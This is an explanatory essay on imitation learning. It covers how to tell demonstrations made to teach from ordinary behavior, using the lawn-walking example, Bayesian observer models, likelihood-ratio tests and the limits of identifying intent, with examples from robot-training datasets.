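# Telling Teaching Demonstrations from Ordinary Behavior in Imitation Data

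## What separates a teaching demonstration from ordinary behavior

In imitation learning, a system learns to act from records of people acting. Suppose a robot is learning from a record of a woman walking along the pavement beside a lawn. It already knows that it may walk on pavement, and it has to work out whether the grass is off limits. If the woman was simply on her way somewhere, her walk is weak evidence that it is, because plenty of people keep to the pavement even when they are free to cross a lawn. If she was teaching the robot where it may walk, the same walk is strong evidence, because she could have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses this example to describe two mistakes the robot could make. It could mistake an ordinary walker for a teacher and become far too sure that the grass is forbidden, or it could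 mistake a teacher for an ordinary walker and learn less from her walk than it could have.

A teaching demonstration is a recorded action or text that its maker produced at least partly so that someone else would learn from it. Ordinary behavior is action or text that people produce for its own purpose, without regard to a learner. Two walks could match step for step but differ in whether the demonstrator, the person whose actions or text a machine later learns from, wanted anyone to learn from them. Datasets rarely include this hidden variable, teaching intent, which is whether, or how strongly, the demonstrator meant to instruct.

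### What a machine takes from a record

A trajectory records the woman's walk as a sequence of situations, with the step she took in each. A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. The most direct way to get a policy from trajectories is behavior cloning, in which engineers train a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation and then let the model act on its predictions. A model cloned from the woman's walk keeps to the pavement whether or not she was teaching. If roadworks close the pavement, the model has learned nothing about whether it may cut across the grass.

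Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer why the demonstrator took the steps she did. It represents her goals as a reward function, a numerical description of what she is trying to achieve and avoid. The function might give points for reaching the far gate and subtract some for each step on forbidden grass. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and searches for a policy that collects them, while the inverse problem starts with the behavior and searches for rewards under which it makes sense. A robot that solved this problem for the walker would know what to do about the roadworks. It needs her intent because the lesson has to carry over to a case she never acted out. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Communication in Action* that if a teacher only wants the learner to repeat one particular activity, she can do no better than perform it and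 let the learner copy her.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. The same cook might wash her hands longer and in full view if a complete novice is watching, to show that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients. Inverse reinforcement learning, they note, typically assumes an expert who is only doing the task. A program built on that assumption would have to interpret the conspicuous washing as a preference for washing or as a mistake.

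Language models learn from people too, mostly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. According to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, ChatGPT was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Pretraining has the form of behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is whatever the writer put next, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, whether they were posting a recipe or a complaint.

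Teaching intent affects cloning more crudely than it affects reward inference. When people demonstrate how to tie a shoe, they move slowly, exaggerate their motions, and pause at the key steps or repeat them, as Ho and colleagues describe in *Communication in Action*. These clues help a watching child see which parts matter. A model trained to reproduce the motions will tend to copy the slowness and the repeats along with the knot.

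### Intent comes in degrees

A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants the shoes tied, and he also wants her to learn. Ho and colleagues call the first aim instrumental, because it concerns the state of the world, and the second belief-directed, because it concerns what an observer comes to believe. The same hand movements have to serve both aims, which can conflict. When he has time, he may undo the bow and start again so that she can learn. When the school bus is about to arrive, he may tie the left shoe to teach her and the right one just to get it done, so the intent to teach can vary even within a single trajectory.

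Milli and Dragan's model of a teacher includes an adjustable weight on informing the learner. At zero, the demonstrator only pursues the task, and as the weight rises she gives up more efficiency to inform the learner. Milli and Dragan also found that people told to teach behaved somewhere between the modeled teacher and a demonstrator modeled as only doing the task. A yes-or-no teaching label on a dataset would therefore be a simplification even if every demonstrator filled it in honestly.

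### Goal, skill, quality and awareness

Teaching intent is easy to confuse with the demonstrator's goal in the task, but people can do something on purpose without meaning anyone to learn from it. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidies up while a child watches, and a wooden block ends up on some paperclips, which stick to it. In one version the adult seems to drop the block by accident and exclaims "Oops!" In another he places it there on purpose without engaging the child. In a third he first says "Look, watch this." The adult acts deliberately in both the second and third versions, but in the second, as far as anyone can tell, he isn't trying to teach.

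Robot datasets often vary whether people have a set goal, but not whether they intend to teach. For *MimicPlay* (2023), an operator handled objects by hand for ten minutes per scene, following curiosity with no set task, while a demonstrator steering a robot worked through sub-goals fixed in advance. This contrast does not justify calling the free handling "ordinary" and the goal-directed runs "teaching", because someone can explore a kitchen to show what the drawers do, and someone else can complete an assigned task without thinking about who will learn from it.

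Skill at a task and intent to teach it can vary independently. In the user study in *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), 15 people collected demonstrations for the same three tasks. Four were unfamiliar with steering a robot remotely, six were somewhat familiar and five were very familiar. They all had the same assignment, so much of the variation in their trajectories presumably came from differences in practice. A competent performance can also be a poor lesson. *Showing versus Doing* illustrates this with the concept "even numbers". The examples 2, 2, 2 are correct, but 2, 18, 202 is a far better set, because a newcomer who saw only twos would probably conclude that the concept was the number two. A teacher has to choose a correct performance that rules out the likely misunderstandings. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial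 Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) treats the two abilities as separate parts of the training. A naive artificial tutor learns to reach the goal, and a pedagogical one also earns reward when it can predict the goal from its own trajectory.

People do not always make such choices, even when their job is to teach. In the game-playing experiment in *Show or Tell?* (2020), most of those who taught by demonstration played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. So an expert, efficient trajectory may come from someone who was trying to teach and thought that meant playing well. Teaching mannerisms are stronger evidence of intent to teach than their absence is against it.

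Recording quality doesn't show whether the operator was teaching. *MolmoAct2* (2026) filtered DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, down to 74,604 episodes that were marked successful, had at least one valid language instruction, and contained no significant pauses. These are sensible standards for training data, but a bored operator's clean run would meet them as readily as a careful teacher's. A pause before the important step is one sign of teaching, so a filter that removes pauses could also remove some of the evidence of intent. How much it removes depends on why the operators stopped, and many probably stopped only to think or rest.

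Awareness of the camera is probably the hardest of these to separate from intent to teach. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India and was wearing a head camera for the third time, on her employer's orders. She did not know that the footage would train robots until the reporter mentioned it. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. So if the camera changed how she worked, it was not because she was trying to teach a robot.

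People may move differently when they are watched, even if they aren't teaching. Zimmermann, Schiano Lomoriello and Konvalinka (2022), in *Intra-individual behavioural and neural signatures of audience effects and interactions*, had 42 people improvise movements with a slider, sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner watching. The instructions were the same in both conditions, and nobody had anything to communicate. When watched, people made larger, slower and less variable movements. People also exaggerate and slow their movements when they teach, so a test that relied on those two features alone could not distinguish teaching from being watched. The observer may not need to be physically present. The review *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* lists the feeling of being watched through a camera as one trigger of audience effects, and *Audience effects* describes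 robust effects in people who believed someone was watching them over a video link, though they could not see the observer.

The effect varies between experiments. *Effects of social intention on movement kinematics in cooperative actions* found that a partner's presence made people slightly slower to start moving but had no significant effect on any other measure of the movement. The tasks may explain the difference, since improvising with a slider leaves more room for performance than moving an object. Packing aprons is closer to moving objects, so footage of repetitive work may be less prone to this confusion than footage of people who are free to choose how they move.

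### Where the usual data sources fall

Tutorials are at the teaching end of the range. Someone who films how to tie a bowline chooses the camera angle, speed and order of steps to help the viewer, and often doesn't need the knot. At the other end are activity logs, which record people's clicks, edits and purchases as they use software for their own purposes. Recordings of human drivers belong there too. Milli and Dragan give the example of a car that learns by observing drivers, where it makes sense to assume that people are just pursuing their own objective.

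Web text falls at many points on the scale. It includes repair manuals and encyclopedia articles, which are written to inform, as well as gossip and shopping lists. A single page can contain both kinds, as when a stranger patiently answers a puzzled forum post, so the useful unit for text is the passage, or at most the page. The teaching in web text is also almost always meant for human readers, who have background knowledge that a model lacks early in its training.

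Workplace footage such as Kirubakaran's is similar to the activity logs, though the camera complicates the comparison. Paid recordings of chores look much the same, since both are egocentric video, shot with a head-worn camera that shows what the wearer sees and does, but the people recording chores know that a robot will eventually learn from the video. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports on men and women who record domestic jobs to train robots. Yang describes a company, Micro1, that sends its contractors headgear, filming instructions and a list of tasks, and expects at least ten hours of video a week. Hourly pay and a weekly quota, however, give these workers no particular reason to make the chore clear to the robot.

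Reece Rogers of *Wired* spent a week at this kind of work, tying his shoes and making salads with a phone strapped to his forehead. In the passage that Longreads quotes, he hunches over a cucumber so that the camera can catch all ten fingers. That hunch is hard to classify. Rogers changed his posture for the sake of whoever would use the video, which Kirubakaran had no reason to do, but he didn't change how he sliced the cucumber. The father with the shoelaces, by contrast, adapts the task itself to what his daughter might get wrong. Rogers therefore seems to belong low on the scale, but above zero.

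Companies describe all of this as teaching. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) says that the startup Memories.ai pays people to show robots how to do their jobs, and the company reports more than a million hours of first-person video from a single month. At Objectways, the Indian firm that had collected footage like Kirubakaran's, young men record themselves using robot-like claws to screw bottle lids off and on about 100 times. "We are teaching the robots what needs to be done," an employee told NPR. That fairly describes the firm's purpose, but a man repeating the task for the hundredth time may not share that purpose in a way that changes how he turns the lid.

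Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot to record a demonstration, is a middle case that is hard to classify for the same reason. Steering a robot arm through a kitchen task costs fifty times as much as doing the task by hand, so nobody would do it unless a machine was going to learn from it.

The data is intended for a learner from the start, but the operator usually just has to complete the task.

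*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which a collector sets up the robot in a new scene and enters the tasks that the scene allows. For each episode, the software picks a task at random, and the collector performs it and marks whether it succeeded. The designers wanted to prevent mistakes such as a camera that cannot see the robot, to encourage variety, and to leave collectors some creative choice of scenes and tasks. Those aims serve the learner, but they don't include making any single trajectory more informative about why the collector acted as she did.

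Operators who choose their own tasks may not choose as a teacher would. *BC-Z* (2022) assigned tasks at random because operators who picked their own favored demonstrations that were easy to perform. A teacher would presumably favor whatever the learner had not yet grasped. This is modest evidence, since it concerns only the choice of task and doesn't show how operators acted once they had one.

Scripts also make teaching demonstrations harder to identify. For *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), operators followed written instructions and recorded five to ten test episodes, which researchers reviewed for quality. For some of the harder tasks, including one with shirts and one with laces, the researchers also taught the operators the best strategy in a short in-person tutorial. If a script calls for slow, well-separated movements, the trajectories will look somewhat like a lesson, even when the operator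 is only following instructions.

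## Theory: models of a demonstrator who teaches and one who only acts

Slowness and pausing are poor evidence of teaching by themselves. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues instead wrote one formula for how a person chooses actions when only doing a task and another for how she chooses them when teaching it. We can then calculate which formula makes a given record of actions more probable. The example of the woman beside the lawn is simple enough to work out by hand.

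### Someone who is only acting

The formula for ordinary behavior rests on a quantity called Q. For a given situation and action, Q is the total reward a person can expect in the long run if she takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The model is

P(action | situation, R, acting) ∝ exp(Q / λ)

Here R is her reward function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is its exp(Q / λ) divided by the sum of exp(Q / λ) over all available actions. λ sets how erratic she is. When it is close to zero, she almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she picks nearly at random. (The paper calls λ an "inverse temperature", but it behaves as a temperature.) The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of her actions and, if the environment is unpredictable, the probabilities of the outcomes.

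Suppose the woman has only two paths, one across the grass and one along the pavement. If the grass is allowed, the two are equally good, so she takes each with probability 0.5. If it is forbidden, she crosses it with probability 0.1, because people are sometimes hurried or absent-minded. She is then nine times as likely to take the pavement, and since exp(2.2) is about 9, the formula values the forbidden path at about 2.2λ less than the pavement. If the probability of crossing forbidden grass were zero, a single step on the grass would prove that it was allowed, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one pedestrian.

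### What a literal observer concludes

A literal observer, a learner that takes every demonstrator to be simply acting, runs this model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(R | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | R, acting) × P(R)

P(R) is the observer's belief in each reward function before it sees anything. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the grass is forbidden, then watches the woman take the pavement. That path had probability 0.9 if the grass was forbidden and 0.5 if it was allowed, so the robot's belief that the grass is forbidden becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. If she had crossed the grass, its belief that the grass is allowed would have become 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83.

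The answer is only 0.64 mainly because the pavement is also a perfectly good choice when the grass is allowed. Her occasional lapses hardly matter, since if she never stepped on forbidden grass, the answer would still be only 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that whenever an action is among the best choices under two different goals, a literal observer who sees it once cannot become certain of either goal, however rational it takes the person to be. They call this limit an inference ceiling. For a case like the lawn, with one best action under the goal in question and two under the alternative, a prior belief b can rise no higher than 2b / (1 + b).

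That ceiling can affect what a robot does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study assistance games, in which a person and a robot take turns acting toward a goal that only the person knows. In their example, the two stack blocks into one of two shapes. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, the ceiling for the right one is below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever block the person places next.

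The ceiling applies only to a single observation. Each pavement walk multiplies the odds that the grass is forbidden by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5). After six walks, a literal observer would be about 97 percent sure, but one walk can be enough if the woman is teaching.

### A teacher who chooses what to show

The model of the teacher comes from research on teaching by example, including *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014). What a learner can infer from an example depends on how someone chose it. Suppose the learner is working out what a word means. In weak sampling, someone points to a random object in a room and says truthfully whether the word applies to it. Her choice of object doesn't depend on the word's meaning, so only her yes or no is informative. In strong sampling, she picks at random from the objects the word applies to. If the room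 holds six animals, three of them cats, each cat has a one-in-three chance of being picked when the word means "cat" and a one-in-six chance when it means "animal", so a single cat favors the narrower meaning two to one. A teacher instead picks the example that best rules out the likely misunderstandings.

Ho and colleagues kept this rule and swapped trajectories for examples and reward functions for concepts:

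P(trajectory | R, teaching) ∝ P(R | trajectory, literal observer)^α

The teacher imagines a literal observer watching each trajectory she could perform, and favors those that would leave the observer most confident in the truth. The exponent α sets how strongly she favors them. When α is zero, she chooses at random. When α is one, she chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the truth. As α grows, her choices concentrate on the single most convincing trajectory.

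Suppose α = 4 in the lawn example. If the grass is allowed, a grass path would leave the literal observer with a belief of 0.83 in the truth, and a pavement path would leave it with 0.36. Raised to the fourth power, these become 0.482 and 0.016, so the teacher crosses the grass with probability 0.482 / 0.498, or 0.967. If the grass is forbidden, the corresponding beliefs are 0.17 and 0.64, and she crosses with probability 0.004. When the grass is allowed, the teacher therefore strongly prefers to cross it, while the ordinary walker had no preference between the paths. Ho and colleagues prove a similar result for a small grid with two possible goals. When two routes to a goal are equally good for the task, a teacher avoids the one that someone heading for the other goal would be more likely to use.

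A pragmatic observer assumes that every demonstrator is teaching, so it applies Bayes' rule with the teacher's probabilities instead of the ordinary walker's. After seeing one pavement path, it is 97 percent sure that the grass is forbidden, and after seeing one grass path, it is more than 99 percent sure that the grass is allowed.

In earlier work on robot arms that Ho and colleagues cite, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) drew a closely related distinction between predictable motion, which an observer expects once he knows the goal, and legible motion, which lets him work out the goal quickly. An arm reaching for the left of two cups might swing wide to the left, which is inefficient but soon shows which cup it is reaching for. In the notation above, predictability concerns the probability of a trajectory given R, and legibility concerns the probability of R given the trajectory. The teacher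 in *Showing versus Doing* in effect makes her motion legible.

Pragmatic reasoning could continue further, with the teacher imagining a pragmatic observer instead of a literal one, the observer expecting her to do so, and so on. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, the learner already knows that the teacher is helping, so how the teacher chooses examples and how the learner interprets them depend on each other from the start. *Showing versus Doing* stops after one round, with a teacher who imagines a literal observer. Ho and colleagues note in *Communication in Action* that models of this kind usually get their predictive power within a few layers of reasoning.

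Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is worth having even when its model of the person is inaccurate, because it responds more to what she does, giving her more control over the outcome. This is partly a reply to Milli and Dragan, who worry about what happens when the person isn't teaching at all. The argument is reasonable for a robot working beside someone who can see it going wrong and correct it. It has little force for a system trained on recordings, because the people recorded can't correct it.

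### Weighing the lesson against the task

The 2016 formula gives an odd result in the lawn example. With α set to 1, the teacher crosses forbidden grass with probability 0.21, about twice as often as someone who is only out walking. The task affects the teacher's choices only through what an observer would infer from them, so a teacher with a low α has no reason apart from teaching to stay off the grass. A high α removes the problem in this example, but only because crossing the grass would teach the observer so badly.

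Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, repaired this by giving the teacher a reward of her own at every step:

teacher's reward = task reward + κ × (observer's new belief in the true R − its old belief)

She then plans as the ordinary actor does, but with this combined reward in place of the task reward. *Communication in Action* uses the same rule but writes the weight as β, while Milli and Dragan keep κ. The two terms of the sum correspond to instrumental and belief-directed aims. Ho and colleagues credit this distinction to *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank.

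In the lawn example, stepping on forbidden grass carries a penalty of 2.2, with rewards measured in units of λ. Whichever rule holds, choosing the more informative path over the less informative one raises the literal observer's belief in the true rule by 0.48. A teacher with κ = 0 behaves like the ordinary walker, crossing allowed grass with probability 0.5 and forbidden grass with probability 0.1. These probabilities become 0.62 and 0.06 with κ = 1, and 0.92 and 0.01 with κ = 5. However small κ is, she never steps on forbidden grass more often than someone who isn't teaching.

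Because the reward depends on the change in the observer's belief, a teacher can't keep collecting it by going in circles. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the changes add up to the observer's final belief minus the initial one, so a teacher who misleads the observer loses as much reward as she gains by correcting the mistake afterwards.

Repetition can still make sense for a teacher, because her choice depends on what the observer believes so far as well as on where she is. When she returns to a tile, the observer's belief has changed, and a second crossing may add to it. An ordinary actor's choice depends only on where she is, so returning to the same spot usually brings her no closer to her goal. In the grid game that Ho and colleagues use, people showing that a color is safe sometimes step back and forth over it. The 2018 model can represent such sequences directly, while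 the 2016 version could only pick from a fixed list of complete trajectories. The newer model can also handle environments in which an action sometimes fails.

The same trade-off appears in research on how people read designed objects. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), participants placed identical-looking keys on trays so that another player could guess which key opened which door. The paper's "literal designer" places keys to save the player walking. Its "pragmatic designer" also considers what a player who went by distance alone would guess. If two trays are equally convenient for door 1 but one is just as close to door 2, the literal designer has no preference, while the pragmatic designer avoids the ambiguous tray, as every participant did. A player who finds a key can then reason backwards from the tray to the door, just as a pragmatic observer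 reasons from the path to the lawn. Across all the layouts, the pragmatic designer's choices correlated with people's at 0.95, against 0.32 for the literal designer's, though the parameters were tuned to the same data.

### An observer who is unsure

Someone who downloads a dataset usually doesn't know which kind of observer to build. An uncertain observer infers the reward function and the teaching intent together:

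P(R, intent | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | R, intent) × P(R) × P(intent)

In the lawn example, any walk has four possible explanations, one for each pairing of rule and intent. In the table, all four start out equally likely and the teacher has α = 4.

| Explanation | Chance of a pavement path | Belief after a pavement path | Belief after a grass path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, grass allowed | 0.500 | 0.206 | 0.318 |
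| Acting, grass forbidden | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.064 |
| Teaching, grass allowed | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.615 |
| Teaching, grass forbidden | 0.996 | 0.410 | 0.003 |

After a pavement path, the two "forbidden" rows add up to 0.78. This is the average of the literal observer's 0.64 and the pragmatic observer's 0.97, weighted by the robot's updated probability for each intent. Nearly all of the remaining 0.22 is in the row where the woman is just walking and the grass is fine.

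The robot can be fairly confident about the lawn but learns much less about whether the woman was teaching. The probability it assigns to teaching goes from 0.50 to 0.42 after a pavement path, and to 0.62 after a grass path. If both rules are equally likely, an ordinary walker takes the pavement 70 percent of the time and a teacher 51 percent, so a pavement path is only slightly more typical of someone who isn't teaching.

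The results therefore depend heavily on the prior on intent. An even split simplifies the arithmetic, but it surely far overstates how often people in most street footage are teaching. If only one walker in twenty is a teacher, a grass path raises the belief in teaching from 0.05 to 0.08, and a pavement path leaves the belief that the grass is forbidden at 0.65, almost the same as the literal observer's. The formula also treats rule and intent as independent, which is doubtful because people may be more inclined to teach surprising rules.

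This method has a close ancestor in research on how children decide whom to believe. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modeled a child who hears someone name an unfamiliar object. The child has to infer the correct name s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k) and whether she is helpful (h), all from the label she gives:

P(s, k, h | label) ∝ P(label | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

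In this model, a knowledgeable informant believes the truth, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant then chooses the label most likely to make the child share her belief, and an unhelpful one chooses labels to prevent that. If the child knows an object is a ball and hears an informant call it a shoe, the child judges the informant to be less knowledgeable or less helpful and trusts her less about the next object. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work with a "doubly Bayesian" model of people who face sources that lie or slant their reports.

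*Communication in Action* rightly compares the uncertain observer to these models, but in *Epistemic trust* the alternative to helping is hindering, whereas here it is acting for one's own purposes. Teachers and liars both think carefully about the learner, while someone walking to the shops isn't thinking about the learner at all. Walking also gets the walker somewhere, whereas a label has no use except to tell somebody something. A detector of teaching intent therefore needs a separate model of what people do for their own purposes, and much of its accuracy will depend on that model. The uncertain observer also leaves out k, since it assumes the woman knows whether the grass is forbidden, which a tourist might not.

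The formula gives each trajectory a single intent, either teaching or acting. A father who ties one shoe as a lesson and the other in a hurry doesn't fit that very well. Milli and Dragan tried a looser model in which the person draws each action from the teacher's probabilities with some fixed chance m and from the ordinary actor's with chance 1 − m:

P(action) = m × P(action | teaching) + (1 − m) × P(action | acting)

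This allows intent to come and go within a trajectory, but only at random, so it cannot represent the arrival of the school bus. One could also treat κ as the unknown and infer how much weight the demonstrator gave to informing anyone. Each refinement adds a quantity to estimate from the same few steps.

### Testing many demonstrations by one person

A single walk provides little evidence of whether a person meant to teach, but fifty walks by the same person provide much more, provided she meant to teach in all of them or in none. The standard tool is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the whole set under the teaching model divided by its probability under the model of ordinary behavior.

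Suppose a researcher knows that the grass is allowed and sees the woman cross it five times. The teacher with α = 4 would do that with probability 0.85 and the ordinary walker with probability 0.03, so the ratio is 27 to 1 in favor of teaching. If she takes the pavement on the sixth walk, the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1, because a committed teacher would hardly ever do that. The test is far weaker on a forbidden lawn, because both kinds of walker keep to the pavement. Each walk then multiplies the ratio by only 1.1, and it takes about thirty walks to reach 20 to 1. Watching the same person under several rules helps. The participants in the grid experiments of Ho and colleagues played one round with each of eight reward functions.

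In that calculation the teacher's settings were fixed beforehand. In practice nobody knows them, so the researcher fits both models to the person's demonstrations and computes

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the best teaching model − log-likelihood of the best ordinary model)

The ordinary model is a special case of the teaching model, because a teacher with κ = 0 only does the task. The teaching model can therefore never fit worse, and Λ is never negative. Because extra flexibility alone can improve the fit, Λ is usually compared with a chi-squared distribution to test whether the improvement is larger than flexibility would produce. With three extra parameters, someone who was only acting should produce a Λ above 7.8 about one time in twenty.

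In 2018, Ho and colleagues switched off teaching differently, by having the imagined observer believe that people move almost at random. Such an observer learns nothing from any action, so the teacher gains nothing by being informative and just does the task. The researchers ran the test once per reward function, each time pooling data from 29 people. For *Communication in Action*, they fitted each person's demonstrations separately, which is closer to what someone screening a dataset would want, and then summed the results for each group. In both papers, the test mostly separated people told to show the task from people told only to do it.

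The chi-squared test is less reliable here than it looks. When κ is zero, the parameters that describe the imagined observer have no effect on behavior, and κ itself is at the edge of its permitted range. The usual theory covers neither situation. The number of extra parameters to count is also unclear, since the main text of *Communication in Action* has three per person and its supplement has four. For a more robust check, the researchers shuffled the "do" and "show" labels among participants 10,000 times to see whether the difference in average Λ could be due to chance. This works well in an experiment, but it can't be used on an unlabeled dataset because it requires one group known to be teaching and another known not to be. A researcher without labels could instead simulate many demonstrations from the fitted ordinary model and see how large Λ gets when nobody is teaching.

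The researchers also knew the reward function in every round, because they had told the participants which colors were safe. With ordinary data, a researcher would have to average both likelihoods over every candidate reward function, as the uncertain observer does. This could remove much of the difference between the two likelihoods.

A model can predict a demonstrator's behavior better than another and still be worse for learning rewards. Milli and Dragan prove this with a made-up dataset of nine observations, two possible hidden causes and three possible behaviors. One model makes the data four times more probable than the other does. But it treats one of the behaviors as equally likely under both causes, so seeing that behavior doesn't help it infer the cause, and it gives the true causes a combined probability of 0.125. The model that predicts less well favors the true cause in two of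 the three ambiguous cases and gives the true causes a combined probability of 0.148. (The paper prints a wrong exponent in the calculation of 0.148, but the conclusion stands.) Choosing a model by how well it predicts the demonstrator's behavior is therefore sensible for detecting teaching, but if the aim is to recover what she wanted, the choice needs a separate check.

### What it costs, and what has to be known first

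These calculations take seconds for two paths and two rules, but the time needed grows quickly with path length. The 2016 method lists every trajectory up to a maximum length and discards those too improbable for an ordinary actor. With four possible moves per step, there are about 4 million sequences of eleven steps and roughly a quadrillion of twenty-five, and some participants took more than twenty-five steps.

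The later models don't need the list, but they have to plan over the observer's beliefs as well as the positions on the grid. Beliefs vary continuously, so Ho and colleagues replaced them with a finite set of points that an observer would be likely to reach and solved that simplified problem exactly. Fitting the model to people's behavior also took a lot of computation. For the first experiment in *Communication in Action*, which used a game with three colors of tile, they searched a grid of about 10.6 million combinations of values for seven parameters, using a university's high-throughput computing center. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions to assistance games as intractable in general. Their method finds an exact solution in a single round of best responses, but only for games where the person's first action can reveal the goal completely.

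Faster computers would reduce computation time, but someone would still have to supply the information that every formula needs.

In the grid game, each of three colors is either safe or dangerous, which gives eight candidate reward functions, and the true one is always among them. Ten such features would give 1,024 candidates. Nobody can write the full list for a real kitchen, and if the demonstrator cares about something that isn't on it, the detours she makes because of it may look like teaching. For example, a person who always walks around one corner of a lawn might be teaching an observer about that corner, or she might be avoiding a dog.

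The formulas also require a model of the environment that specifies what each action does and which other actions she could have taken. If roadworks had closed the pavement that morning, crossing the grass would be much weaker evidence about the rule and no evidence that she wanted to teach it. A head-mounted camera often won't record the alternatives.

The learner a teacher has in mind may differ from the system that eventually trains on the data. In the 2018 simulations, Ho and colleagues set the ordinary actor's temperature at 0.08, but the teacher imagined an observer who believed it was 3.0 and therefore expected people to behave far more erratically than they do. They chose these values because the resulting trajectories looked like those of real participants. In the lawn example, if the teacher imagines a learner who thinks ordinary walkers ignore a ban 40 percent of the time instead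 of 10, crossing allowed grass will seem to her a much weaker signal. With α still at 4, she would cross it with probability 0.69 instead of 0.967. A robot that didn't know this would be 97 percent sure that the grass was forbidden after seeing her take the pavement once, when it should be 69 percent sure.

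## Theory: what the recorded data cannot settle

If a researcher has too few walks to tell a teacher from an ordinary walker, recording more can help, unless both take the same paths in the same long-run proportions. A hidden variable is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to determine its value. In the lawn example, fairly small changes in the assumptions can change whether teaching intent is identifiable.

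### A teacher, or a woman who likes grass

Suppose everyone knows that the grass is allowed, and a researcher has filmed the woman often enough to establish her habits. She crosses the grass on 96.7 percent of her walks, exactly as the teacher with α = 4 would. An ordinary walker would do the same if she got enjoyment worth 3.4λ from walking on grass, since the formula for ordinary action then makes the grass about 30 times as likely as the pavement. Filming more walks on this lawn would not reveal whether she is teaching or just enjoys the grass, because both explanations predict the same behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly shows that if two reward functions produce the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator that uses only those trajectories can tell them apart.

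The difference matters when the robot watches her on a new lawn whose rule it doesn't know. The grass lover would cross forbidden grass 77 percent of the time, because her enjoyment outweighs the penalty of 2.2λ, while the teacher would cross it 0.4 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, a robot that sees her cross should be 56 percent sure that the grass is allowed if she is a grass lover, and more than 99 percent sure if she is a teacher.

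The same tie occurs beyond the lawn example. In the 2018 model of Ho and colleagues, the teacher plans as an ordinary actor does, except that she earns a bonus when the learner's belief moves toward the truth. If the researcher counts the learner's belief as part of the teacher's situation, she is an ordinary actor with an unusual reward function. An ordinary model that allows any reward function, including ones that depend on someone else's beliefs, therefore contains every teacher. The teaching model contains every ordinary actor as the case κ = 0. Each model can fit anything the other can, so the likelihood ratio between their best fits is always 1.

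The learner's belief influences the teacher's behavior even if the model omits it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints. A robot that ignored the learner would probably attribute the teacher's detours to a preference for grass.

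Such a fondness always exists. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a recipe that fits any behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it in a given situation. For the woman on the allowed lawn, the rewards are −0.03 for the grass and −3.4 for the pavement. If the situation includes everything she has done so far, the recipe also covers pauses, repeats and returns. The recipe explains nothing, but a likelihood test cannot penalize it for that.

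Some rewards never affect behavior. Suppose someone gives the woman points for each step toward the gate, takes away the same number for each step away from it, and takes back the balance when she arrives. Her total is the same by every route, so she walks as before. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it is one reason that rewards are never fully identifiable from behavior in one environment. The teacher's bonus has nearly the same form, since it rewards rises in the learner's belief and penalizes falls. It changes her behavior because she keeps the balance at the end, when the learner leaves knowing something. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a demonstrator who enjoyed the learner's growing understanding but lost all of that reward when the lesson ended would walk like someone who had no interest in him.

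### Restricting rewards to the physical world

One remedy is to assume the ordinary actor cares only about physical things, such as which tile she is on. This doesn't help with the grass lover, whose taste is physical, but it does help with repetition.

A person heading for a goal worth 10 points steps back and forth over a colored tile on the way. If each step of delay takes 5 percent off the value of whatever lies ahead, one round trip of two steps lowers the value of the goal by about one point. She should never start if the tile rewards for a round trip are smaller than that loss, and she should keep going indefinitely if they are larger, because each time she returns she is in the same place with the same goal ahead of her. She is indifferent only if the two are exactly equal. A perfectly rational actor with physical rewards therefore has almost no reason to go back exactly twice and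 then finish, but a teacher has a good reason to do so if the learner understands by then.

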